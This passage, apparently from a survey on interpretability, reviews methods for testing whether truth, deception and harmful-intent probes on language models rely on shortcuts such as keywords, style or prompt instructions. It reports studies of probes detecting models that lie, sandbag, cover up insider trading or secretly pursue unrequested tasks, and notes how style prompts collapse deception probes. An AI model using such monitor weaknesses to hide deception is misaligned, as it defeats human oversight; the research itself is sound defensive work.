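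Eshuijs and colleagues then replaced the activations of one part of the model at a time with activations from a review containing a neutral name. The planted name affected the prediction mainly through a few attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. These heads were in late layers and carried information from the name to the last token. To test this route, they ran reviews containing a random name but copied in the activations that the planted name produces along it. This reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss, so the route explains much but not all of the effect.

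The same approach could work for a truth probe. The activation h is the sum of the token's initial vector x₀, the outputs aⱼ of the attention heads up to that layer, and the outputs mₖ of the small networks. The score therefore splits into the same parts:

w·h + b = w·x₀ + Σ w·aⱼ + Σ w·mₖ + b

Each head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so a researcher can calculate how much of the full stop's score came directly from "officially". Eshuijs and colleagues use a similar breakdown to trace a classifier's decision back to words. This kind of breakdown can miss indirect effects, such as when "officially" changes the activation at "capital", which then influences the full stop.

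### How much a probe can memorise

A probe may do well on a task because it recognises individual words and has memorised the label that usually goes with each one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose measuring this capacity by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. If "run" gets the tag for adjectives, every "run" counts as an adjective. They define

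selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The results, in per cent, were:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network | 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The neural network was barely better than the linear probe at tagging parts of speech but much better at memorising random tags, so its 97% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The difference between layers suggests that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which may be why probes on that layer do slightly better at part-of-speech tagging.

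The network's mistakes also seemed to come from shortcuts. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined the ending "-s" with separate signs that the word was part of a name. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

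A truth probe gives one score per statement, so the closest equivalent would be to assign each city a random label and use it for every statement about that city. High accuracy on new statements about the same cities would show that this kind of probe can recognise the cities, but not that a probe trained on truth labels does so.

Low selectivity is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method had 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points lower than on real tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, since activations that clearly encode word identity make those labels easier to learn. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also treats low selectivity as inconclusive about whether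 a probe has used spurious features.

A control can also target one suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link to success. On average, the real probes' AUROC was 0.284 higher than the controls' in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B.

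For the geography dataset, one could shuffle the truth labels separately among the statements that contain "officially" and among those that don't. Of the 100 statements with the word, 90 would still have the label "true", but the labels would no longer depend on geography. A control probe could then reach an AUROC of about 0.90 by detecting the word. A real probe with a higher score must also be using something else, but it may still rely on the word. In the two-coordinate example, discriminant analysis relies heavily on the word but would still beat this control, with an AUROC of 0.97.

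### Comparing the probe with a keyword direction

A more direct test is to train a second probe to detect the suspected keyword and compare the two directions. If w is the truth probe's direction and k is the keyword probe's, the absolute cosine is

|cos(w, k)| = |w·k| / (‖w‖ ‖k‖)

The measure is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same or exactly opposite. A researcher could also train the second probe on a suspected shortcut other than a word, such as compliance with instructions, which Von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes track.

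Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tested whether this cosine indicates harmful shortcuts. The study concerns fine-tuned models, not truth probes on a frozen model. Singh trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B to classify the sentiment of short texts, after planting one of two shortcuts in the training data. In one, negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive texts began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third experiment used a task about whether one sentence implies another, which has a natural shortcut because pairs sharing many words are more often labelled as implications.

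The capitals lowered accuracy the most. When 99% of the training texts followed the pattern, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% without the shortcut to 49.0%, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

Singh repeatedly paused training to fit one linear probe for the task label and another for the shortcut, then calculated the absolute cosine between the two. The final cosines and accuracy gaps below come from a separate set of runs at the 99% level. The gap is the accuracy when the shortcut always agrees with the label minus the accuracy when it is absent or uninformative.

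| Shortcut | Cosine, Llama | Cosine, Gemma | Gap, Llama | Gap, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.284 | 0.225 | 30.2 points | 37.4 points |
| Speaker label | 0.007 | 0.009 | 14.0 points | 11.5 points |

Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's, and treats the speaker label as a relatively harmless comparison. But the speaker label's accuracy gaps of 14.0 and 11.5 points are close to the 15.0 and 13.0 points for shared words, which Singh counts as a harmful shortcut. So accuracy can drop substantially even when the cosine between the two directions is near zero.

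Singh also added a training penalty that discourages alignment between the two directions. Accuracy without the shortcut rose for capitals and shared words but hardly changed for the speaker label. All four improvements were exactly 10.0 points, which is unusual for separate training runs, and the plots of repeated runs label the additional curves "illustrative seed variants". The result needs independent replication.

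Fine-tuning can change how a model arranges the task and the shortcut in its activations, whereas training a truth probe changes only the probe's weights. The cosine is still easy to calculate for a truth probe, but the choice of data for the keyword probe matters. In the two-coordinate example, difference-of-means keyword probes give these values:

| Truth probe | Keyword probe trained on the same biased data | Keyword probe trained only on true statements |
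|---|---|---|
| Truth coordinate only | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The 0.37 is a false positive, since the truth-only probe does not respond to the keyword. This value arises because the keyword probe, trained on biased data, also learned to detect truth.

Even with a clean keyword direction, the probe's cosine with it doesn't measure the size of the word's effect. Halving the scale of the word coordinate and refitting discriminant analysis leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the cosine from 0.55 to 0.80. Ying and colleagues' covariance-weighted cosine addresses a similar problem. A more direct measure is w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is the average change in the activation from adding the word to a statement. For discriminant analysis, adding the word changes the score by 2.6 on average, more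 than the difference of 2 between true and false statements with the same wording.

### Erasing the keyword direction

To see what the keyword direction contributes, a researcher can remove it and test the probe again. If k has length 1, removing it as in nullspace projection changes the probe's score to

w·h − (w·k)(h·k) + b

This is easy to calculate because the language model doesn't have to run again. As with edited text, the researcher can keep the old probe to see what the erased direction contributed, or fit a new one to see whether truth is still readable. Jayabahu recommends reporting both a frozen direction and refitted probes before interpreting a difference between conditions as a change in what the model represents.

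In the two-coordinate example, erasing the clean keyword direction leaves only the truth coordinate. The discriminant probe's accuracy then falls from 91.6% to 84.1% in the training domain but rises from 45.5% to 84.1% on data where the keyword agrees with truth only 10% of the time. A small loss in the training domain combined with a large gain on a confounder test is good evidence of a shortcut.

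The result is misleading if the keyword direction also contains information about truth, and Kumar and colleagues prove that it can. Erasing a keyword direction learned from the biased data lowers even the truth-only probe's accuracy, so a researcher who saw only that drop might wrongly conclude that the probe relied on the word.

Erasure can also leave part of the word's influence behind, since a word may affect several directions. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigated this with 62 words and their synonyms. For each word, they subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the word's own average. Because the meanings are similar, the difference should mostly reflect the word's form. They then found the principal components of these differences.

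Before erasure, two uses of the same word with different meanings, such as "bank" for a lender and a riverside, had more similar activations than two different words with the same meaning. Removing 20 components reduced this gap by 37% to 51% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B, and removing 50 reversed it. The components covered 62 words, so a single word may need fewer. Still, the experiment suggests that removing one direction may not be enough, and that removing too many can also distort the result.

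Comparing statements that contain "officially" with the same statements containing "formally" could also give a direction for "officially". Training a new keyword probe after the erasure would show whether a probe can still detect the word. Erasing the same number of random directions would show how much of any drop in performance comes from erasure in general.

### Principal components and a language-model judge

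The cosine and erasure tests both start with a suspected word. Decomposition instead splits activations into many components, which a researcher or another language model can interpret from examples.

Yoo and Skapars applied this approach to the deception probes described earlier. They started with the 100 principal components that had the most variance in the role-play data and looked for a subset that would also work on insider trading and sandbagging. The 100 components contained the necessary information, since probes trained on them with labelled examples from each target dataset had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95.

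Yoo and Skapars first used a greedy search, which starts with no components and adds one at a time. At each step, it fits a probe on the role-play data with each remaining component added in turn, and keeps the component that most improves AUROC on labelled target examples. It stops when no addition improves AUROC by more than 0.001. The search chose 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target. They tested each selection on target examples that the search hadn't used, but still describe the results as an upper bound.

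Yoo and Skapars's second method uses no target data. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples that scored highest and the eight that scored lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how useful that difference would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It was told to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific wording. They had the model rate every component twice. No component received more than 6, and they kept the 19 that received a 6 both times.

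| Target | Ordinary probe | 19 components chosen by the judge | Greedy search with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The judge's selection closed 78% of the gap to the greedy search for insider-trading reports and 25% for sandbagging. A third dataset, in which the model has to confirm or deny insider trading, was a weak test of the method because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874. The judge's 19 components did better than the 81 it rejected on all three datasets. On reports and sandbagging, they also clearly beat the 19 components with the most variance. But Yoo and Skapars don't report results for random sets of 19, so part of the improvement could come from using fewer components.

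Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile. The judge described component 4 as denial versus admission and gave it a 6, but gave component 7 only a 3 for much the same contrast. It also gave a 3 to component 9, which separates talk of medical leave from project updates, although the greedy search chose that component for both reports and sandbagging. The judge may have missed something useful in component 9, or the search may have chosen it because of a pattern specific to the target data.

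Yoo and Skapars also did not test the judge's descriptions causally, such as by removing the chosen components while the model was running. Their experiments used one model and one training set, and studied deception rather than truth.

### Sparse autoencoders

Principal components must be perpendicular, so one component can mix several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites an activation using a larger dictionary of learned features, most of which are inactive on any given token:

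h = Σ fᵢvᵢ + c + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength on this token, c is a constant vector, and ε is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Multiplying by the probe direction splits the probe's score in the same way:

w·h + b = Σ fᵢ(w·vᵢ) + w·c + w·ε + b

The result is a fairly short list of features with their contributions to the score. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. If a feature that responds to "officially" contributes heavily to a truth probe's scores, they have found a possible shortcut without counting words first. The probe may also rely on ε, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained for *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

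In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in a dataset this way. The task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT-3.5 text using Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. They checked the dataset and found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often in a space.

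Kantamneni and colleagues reached the same conclusion with an ordinary logistic-regression probe, whose highest scores across 2.8 million tokens of general text were also on punctuation. The same test can be run on a truth probe, takes little compute and needs no SAE. Using unrelated text also separates the word from the sentences it appeared in during training, although earlier tokens can still affect the scores.

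Removing a suspicious feature may not fix a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues had another language model, o1, rank the eight features behind each of three probes by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two of the probes. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the altered data, so the researchers concluded that spurious features weren't the main reason for the failures. Across their 113 datasets, SAE-based probes had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones.

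Marks and colleagues had more success by removing features from the language model's computation. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies, using activations from the very small model Pythia-70M. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. As with Jayabahu's ally trials, no amount of such data could show whether the classifier should use profession or gender.

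They first estimated each feature's effect on the classifier by approximating how much its error would change if the feature were set to zero. This produced a list of 67 influential features. The researchers then read examples for each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, with these results in per cent:

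| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the features nearly eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender, although the researchers used no labelled examples in which gender and profession disagreed. They relied instead on people to recognise that language about women was irrelevant to whether someone was a nurse. Retraining on the original data then brought the classifier's performance close to that of one trained on balanced data.

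This is strong evidence that feature removal can work even when a shortcut matches every training label, but the classifier predicted professions rather than truth. A feature for the word "officially" would probably be as easy to recognise as one for gendered language. A feature that tracks whether a reply follows instructions might be harder to recognise and easier to mistake for one that tracks honesty.

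### Features that follow the word and not its meaning

The method depends on people interpreting features correctly, and Ait Hou and Hwa give reason for caution. They used words with at least two distinct meanings and checked whether SAE features responded differently to each. A feature counted as blind to meaning if its average strength for the two meanings differed by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18% and 36% of active features were blind by this measure, depending on the model and layer. Using an SAE with four times as many features hardly changed the proportion in GPT-2.

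Ait Hou and Hwa give feature 5132 in a GPT-2 SAE as an example. A public database labels it "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded similarly to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". They say that the feature encodes word form. The evidence clearly shows that the label is wrong, but a feature active on so many words can't identify any one of them. Some of the 18% to 36% may therefore be very general features, so the figure isn't the share tied to particular words.

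A feature that responds to one word can help researchers find a keyword shortcut if its label makes this clear, but a label that describes a meaning can mislead them. For example, a researcher might keep a feature labelled "verified information" in a truth probe without noticing that it also responds to the word "officially" in false statements.

Translation can expose this kind of mistake. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one, so it had been responding largely to the English words rather than the idea of a living room.

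## Training sets that separate truth from its companions

If a researcher suspects that a probe relies on the word "officially", the most direct remedy is to change the training statements so that the word no longer predicts the label, and retrain the probe. This also tests the suspicion. If the retrained probe works where the old one failed, the word's association with the label was part of the problem. If it still fails, something else is wrong, perhaps in addition to the word.

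New training examples usually change several things at once, so the comparison needs a control. When von Klinski and colleagues added forced-opposite questions, they also added chemical symbols as a topic. As a control, they left that topic out. This made almost no difference, so the extra topic can't explain the improvement.

### Balancing a known word

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the word is equally common among true and false statements, whether it appears in half of each or a tenth of each. The word coordinate then has the same average in both classes, so the difference of class means is (2, 0), which gives the word no weight. Discriminant analysis and ridge regression also give it no weight, because its covariance with the label is zero. The probe is then right 84.1% of the time, however the word is distributed in a new domain.

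There are several ways to achieve this balance in the invented geography dataset, where "officially" occurs in 90 of the 100 true statements and 10 of the 100 false ones:

| Method | New sentences to write | Statements to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Discard statements until all four groups have 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Count each of the 20 exceptions nine times | 0 | 200, worth about 72 |
| Write more exceptions until all four groups have 90 | 160 | 360 |
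| Use every statement both with and without the word | 200 | 400 |

The 72 comes from a standard formula for weighted samples, which divides the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares (here, 360²/1,800). Weighting keeps every statement, but 20 of them now carry half the total weight, so their peculiarities matter more. The last method requires the most sentences but is probably the easiest, because adding or deleting "officially" doesn't change whether a statement is true, so nobody has to check new facts.

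Including each statement both with and without the word also works where equal counts alone can fail. In the earlier max-margin example of four statements, the word was balanced, but the probe still used it because the true statement containing it was obscure and the other true statement was well known. Counting some statements more than once wouldn't help, since the margin depends only on where the closest examples lie. Including both versions adds an obscure true statement without the word, at (1, −2), which the tilted probe gets wrong. The eight examples are now symmetrical in the word coordinate, so the max-margin probe gives the word zero weight.

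This assumes adding "officially" shifts every activation by the same amount. If the word shifts activations differently in true and false sentences, the class means might still differ after balancing.

### Words that nobody has listed

Balancing "officially" leaves other differences between the encyclopaedia's sentences and the made-up ones. The true statements may also contain "largest" more often, as in "Lima is the capital and largest city of Peru". Suppose "largest" has its own coordinate, as strong as the one for "officially", and also agrees with truth in 90% of the training statements. The difference of class means is then (2, 3.2, 3.2) before balancing and (2, 0, 3.2) after balancing "officially". In a domain where "largest" agrees with truth only 10% of the time, the probe trained on the balanced set is right 20.8% of the time, the same as the original difference-of-means probe when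 "officially" reversed.

Compilers can protect against many words they haven't listed by writing true and false versions of the same sentence. If "Lima is officially the capital of Peru" and "Lima is officially the capital of Chile" both go into the training set, every word except the country's name is equally common in both classes. Marks and Tegmark wrote their city statements this way and matched the country names by frequency. Assigning wordings at random balances the classes less exactly. With 100 statements in each class, a word that occurs in half of them would still typically be about seven percentage points more common in one class than in the other.

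Even an exact match covers only the words in the training set. If every training statement is affirmative, the probe can still fail on statements containing "not", so researchers had to add negated ones. Pairing also concentrates the difference between the classes in whatever the compiler didn't match, such as the instruction to lie in many deception datasets.

### Training on several styles

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether more varied wording would make a deception probe more robust. This is not the Kumar who was first author of the proof about correlated features. Four of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to give a false answer. A logistic-regression probe on the last token of the reply distinguished the two sets of replies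 with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all four models.

The probe did much worse when the instructions also asked for a particular style, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." Across eight styles, the average AUROC was 0.652 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. In the largest model, the probe was close to chance for every style. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

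Kumar then retrained the probes for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, adding replies in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic), and tested them on the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). The retrained probes had mean AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983, respectively, on the unseen styles and remained perfect on replies with no special style. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse came entirely from the narrow training data.

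The paper's own numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The second experiment also included ordinary probes, trained without any added styles, and they did far better than the ordinary probes in the first experiment. The table compares mean AUROCs on the same four unseen styles:

| Probe | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary training, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
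| Four styles added, second experiment | 0.979 | 0.983 |

For the 27-billion-parameter model, the first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34. The score rose by 0.436 between the two experiments, although the kind of training data stayed the same, and adding the styles raised it by another 0.062. Most of the recovery therefore accompanied the change of layer. Kumar acknowledges this change but doesn't report results for a style-trained probe at layer 27, which would show whether varied data can improve a probe at the layer where it failed. The 4-billion-parameter model's scores also differ between the experiments, but Kumar explains the difference only for the larger model.

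The smaller gain still suggests that style contributed to the probe's errors. Much of the gain came from sarcastic replies, where AUROC rose from 0.793 to 0.932 in the largest model. The ordinary probe already scored 1.000 on childlike replies, so no improvement was possible there.

### What the style-trained probe may still detect

The added data broke associations between style and the label, but every styled prompt still began with "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer". This instruction predicted the label perfectly in both training and testing.

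Kumar's analysis of failed lies suggests that the ordinary probe detects the deceptive prompt, whether or not the deception succeeds. Depending on the model, between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive contained the correct answer despite the instruction to deceive. The probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on successful lies and 0.999 on failed ones in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the largest model. Kumar allows that the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, but thinks the simpler explanation, that it detects the prompt, is more likely. He extends this caution to the style-trained probes.

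The check for successful lies only searched the reply for the reference answer, so it counted "World War II" as a lie when the reference answer was "WWII". But with scores this close to 1, few examples of any kind can have been ranked wrongly, so a better check would hardly change the conclusion.

A word-frequency classifier trained on the text had an AUROC of only about 0.48 to 0.56, so a single telltale word in the replies is unlikely to explain the probe's near-perfect scores. This is further reason to suspect the instruction.

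Kumar also tested whether the probes were measuring entropy, the uncertainty in the model's prediction of the next token. If lying made a model less certain, a probe could detect the uncertainty instead of the lie. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the probe's score and entropy was positive in some cases and negative in others, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.454. Removing the variation associated with entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. This is good evidence that entropy isn't the main signal, at least for the replies Kumar tested, which had no added style.

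Kumar's argument against a single direction for deception is less secure. Kumar cites as evidence the AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80 from probes limited to the largest principal component. But an ordinary linear probe also uses one direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The lower scores show that the useful direction isn't the one along which activations vary most.

Tests on other kinds of deception provide stronger evidence. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the ordinary probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on examples based on the MASK benchmark. Kumar didn't report how the style-trained probes did on these datasets, so their robustness to new styles doesn't show that they are robust to new domains.

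### Adding the examples that cause false alarms

A developer who doesn't know which feature causes a probe's mistakes can still add examples of those mistakes to the training set. One experimenter tried this with a lie detector for Mistral-7B, a small open model. The detector, trained on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, distinguished requested lies from requested facts, but it also flagged fiction, correct answers to reasoning problems, and working computer code. A single unfamiliar word could make its scores much more suspicious, as when a simple subtraction problem involved "qubiots" instead of dollars. When the model was asked whether it liked dogs, the detector reacted to the reply "No" but not to "Yes".

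The experimenter added pieces of fiction to the training data and labelled them honest. A detector trained on this data with logistic regression stopped flagging new fiction and still caught lies told on request. But it continued to flag correct reasoning and code, so the association with fiction was not its only fault.

The same data made a difference-of-means probe useless for its original purpose, and a short calculation suggests why. Let F, C and L be the average activations for facts, fiction and lies. If facts and fiction are equally common among the honest examples, the probe direction is

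(F + C)/2 − L = ½(F − L) + ½(C − L)

Fiction differs from a short false statement in many ways besides honesty, so the difference between the fiction and lie averages (C − L) may be much larger than the difference between the fact and lie averages (F − L). C − L then dominates the probe's direction, and the large variation along it can obscure the difference between facts and lies. Logistic regression can avoid this because it doesn't have to weight features by how much their averages differ.

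These additions also create a new association, because fiction now occurs only among the honest examples. A lie written like a story might escape detection. A safer set would also include story-like lies, such as a fabricated witness statement, so that the style occurs with both labels. The experiment was small, with 20 fiction prompts and 20 factual ones. The result also depended on the model, since a detector built the same way for Phi-3, another small model, hardly reacted to fiction or reasoning even before the additions.

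### Requiring evidence from several parts of a text

Changing the examples may not be enough if the training method rewards a probe for reacting to isolated words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* studies this problem in probes that detect dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. Technical terms caused false alarms even in earlier probes trained on plenty of harmless text from the same fields. The paper attributes this partly to how the probes combine token scores, which lets a few high scores decide the result.

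Their method first averages token scores over 16-token windows, one ending at each token. It then takes a plain average of the eight highest-scoring windows, whereas the older training method gives most weight to the very highest. On harmless examples only, it also adds a penalty when window scores vary widely, with suspicious windows counting more. A harmless biology lesson with one alarming passage therefore gets a larger penalty than one with uniform scores.

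This can prevent a single technical term from triggering the probe, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Suppose every token in a harmless text scores −2 except for one term in the middle, which scores 62. All 16 windows that contain the term average 2, so the eight highest windows also average 2, and the text counts as harmful. This happens because the windows overlap, so the eight highest can all contain the same term. Averaging more than 16 windows would include some that don't contain it.

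The penalty discourages such spikes during training. The table gives results for the chemistry tests in per cent, using a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-alarm rates:

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Eight highest windows | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| With the penalty on harmless texts | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |
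| With the penalty on all texts | 80.95 | 74.69 | 76.95 |

The gains are consistent across models but modest, and for Llama they are about as large as the variation between training runs. Extending the penalty to harmful texts made the results worse, perhaps because a harmful exchange can contain a dangerous request in one place and harmless discussion elsewhere. The researchers report that the finished probe still does worse on harmless professional conversations full of technical terms. These conversations can score high throughout, in which case using evidence from several passages does not prevent false alarms.

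The method also suits some truth-related tasks better than others. A long answer may contain one false sentence among 20 true ones, and a probe that required several suspicious passages could miss the false one. An eight-word statement about a capital city doesn't have several passages to compare.

### Variety and quantity

A very varied training set might make each shortcut less reliable, even when nobody can list all the shortcuts in advance. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, joint training across domains helped truth probes, and ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. *Telling FIBS* reports nearly the opposite for probes that detect when a model outputs a statement it has reason to believe is false.

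The training set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, each with its own topic or format. The researchers used equal numbers of honest and false examples, controlled for transcript length and number of messages, and capped each family at 8,000 transcripts. They tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a task the user hadn't requested.

More transcripts helped every kind of probe, and scores kept rising as the researchers increased the training set from about 3,000 transcripts to 152,980. Every set smaller than the full one had an equal share from each family. Drawing the same number of transcripts from more families raised AUROC by at most 0.015 with about 15,000 transcripts and by at most 0.005 with about 39,000.

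A gain of 0.015 can still matter for a good probe. If AUROC rises from 0.950 to 0.965, the probe makes 30% fewer ranking errors. But the result suggests that adding families soon brings diminishing returns.

The two findings may be compatible. Liu and colleagues compared a single dataset with 41, so their gain includes the effect of the first few additions, which probably break the most obvious associations. The 28 families are also less varied than they may appear. Researchers built 19 of them, which contain 76% of the transcripts, by adding a follow-up question to examples from existing datasets, so drawing on more of these families may change the topic without changing the format much. The two studies also tested different targets, and neither measured how much weight its probes gave to particular words.

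### What the remedies cost

The simplest drawback is lower accuracy in the original domain. In the two-coordinate example, balancing the word lowers discriminant analysis's accuracy in that domain by 7.5 percentage points. Kumar's style-trained probes showed no such loss, but the replies without a special style were so easy to classify that a moderate loss of information might not have lowered accuracy.

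Extra data are easy to make when an edit leaves the label unchanged, but generating new examples with a language model is riskier. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained spam probes on one to ten real spam emails plus others written by GPT-4o-mini. Doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's style, which occurred only in the spam class. A truth dataset would have the same flaw if a language model wrote only the false statements.

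Labels from the new domain are often the most useful addition, but they may be the hardest to get. Liu and colleagues' probes gained about 10 points when the training data included the test datasets, and Yoo and Skapars needed labelled target examples for their most successful choice of components. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied training with few labels when one class is rare. With one to ten positive examples, using all the available negative examples instead of an equal number raised AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest replies on the MASK benchmark. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

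The abundant negatives helped less in a new domain. When the researchers moved the spam probes from emails to text messages, training on all the negatives raised AUROC by only 0.012 with one to ten positives and lowered it by 0.011 with 50 to 150. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes caught 3.1 and 5.9 percentage points less of the spam, respectively.

Even a few labels require someone who can find out the answers. For a truth probe, people can sometimes check a small sample of claims at great expense, for instance by repeating an experiment or searching an archive. These are likely to be the claims that are easier to check, so a probe trained on them could still fail on the rest.
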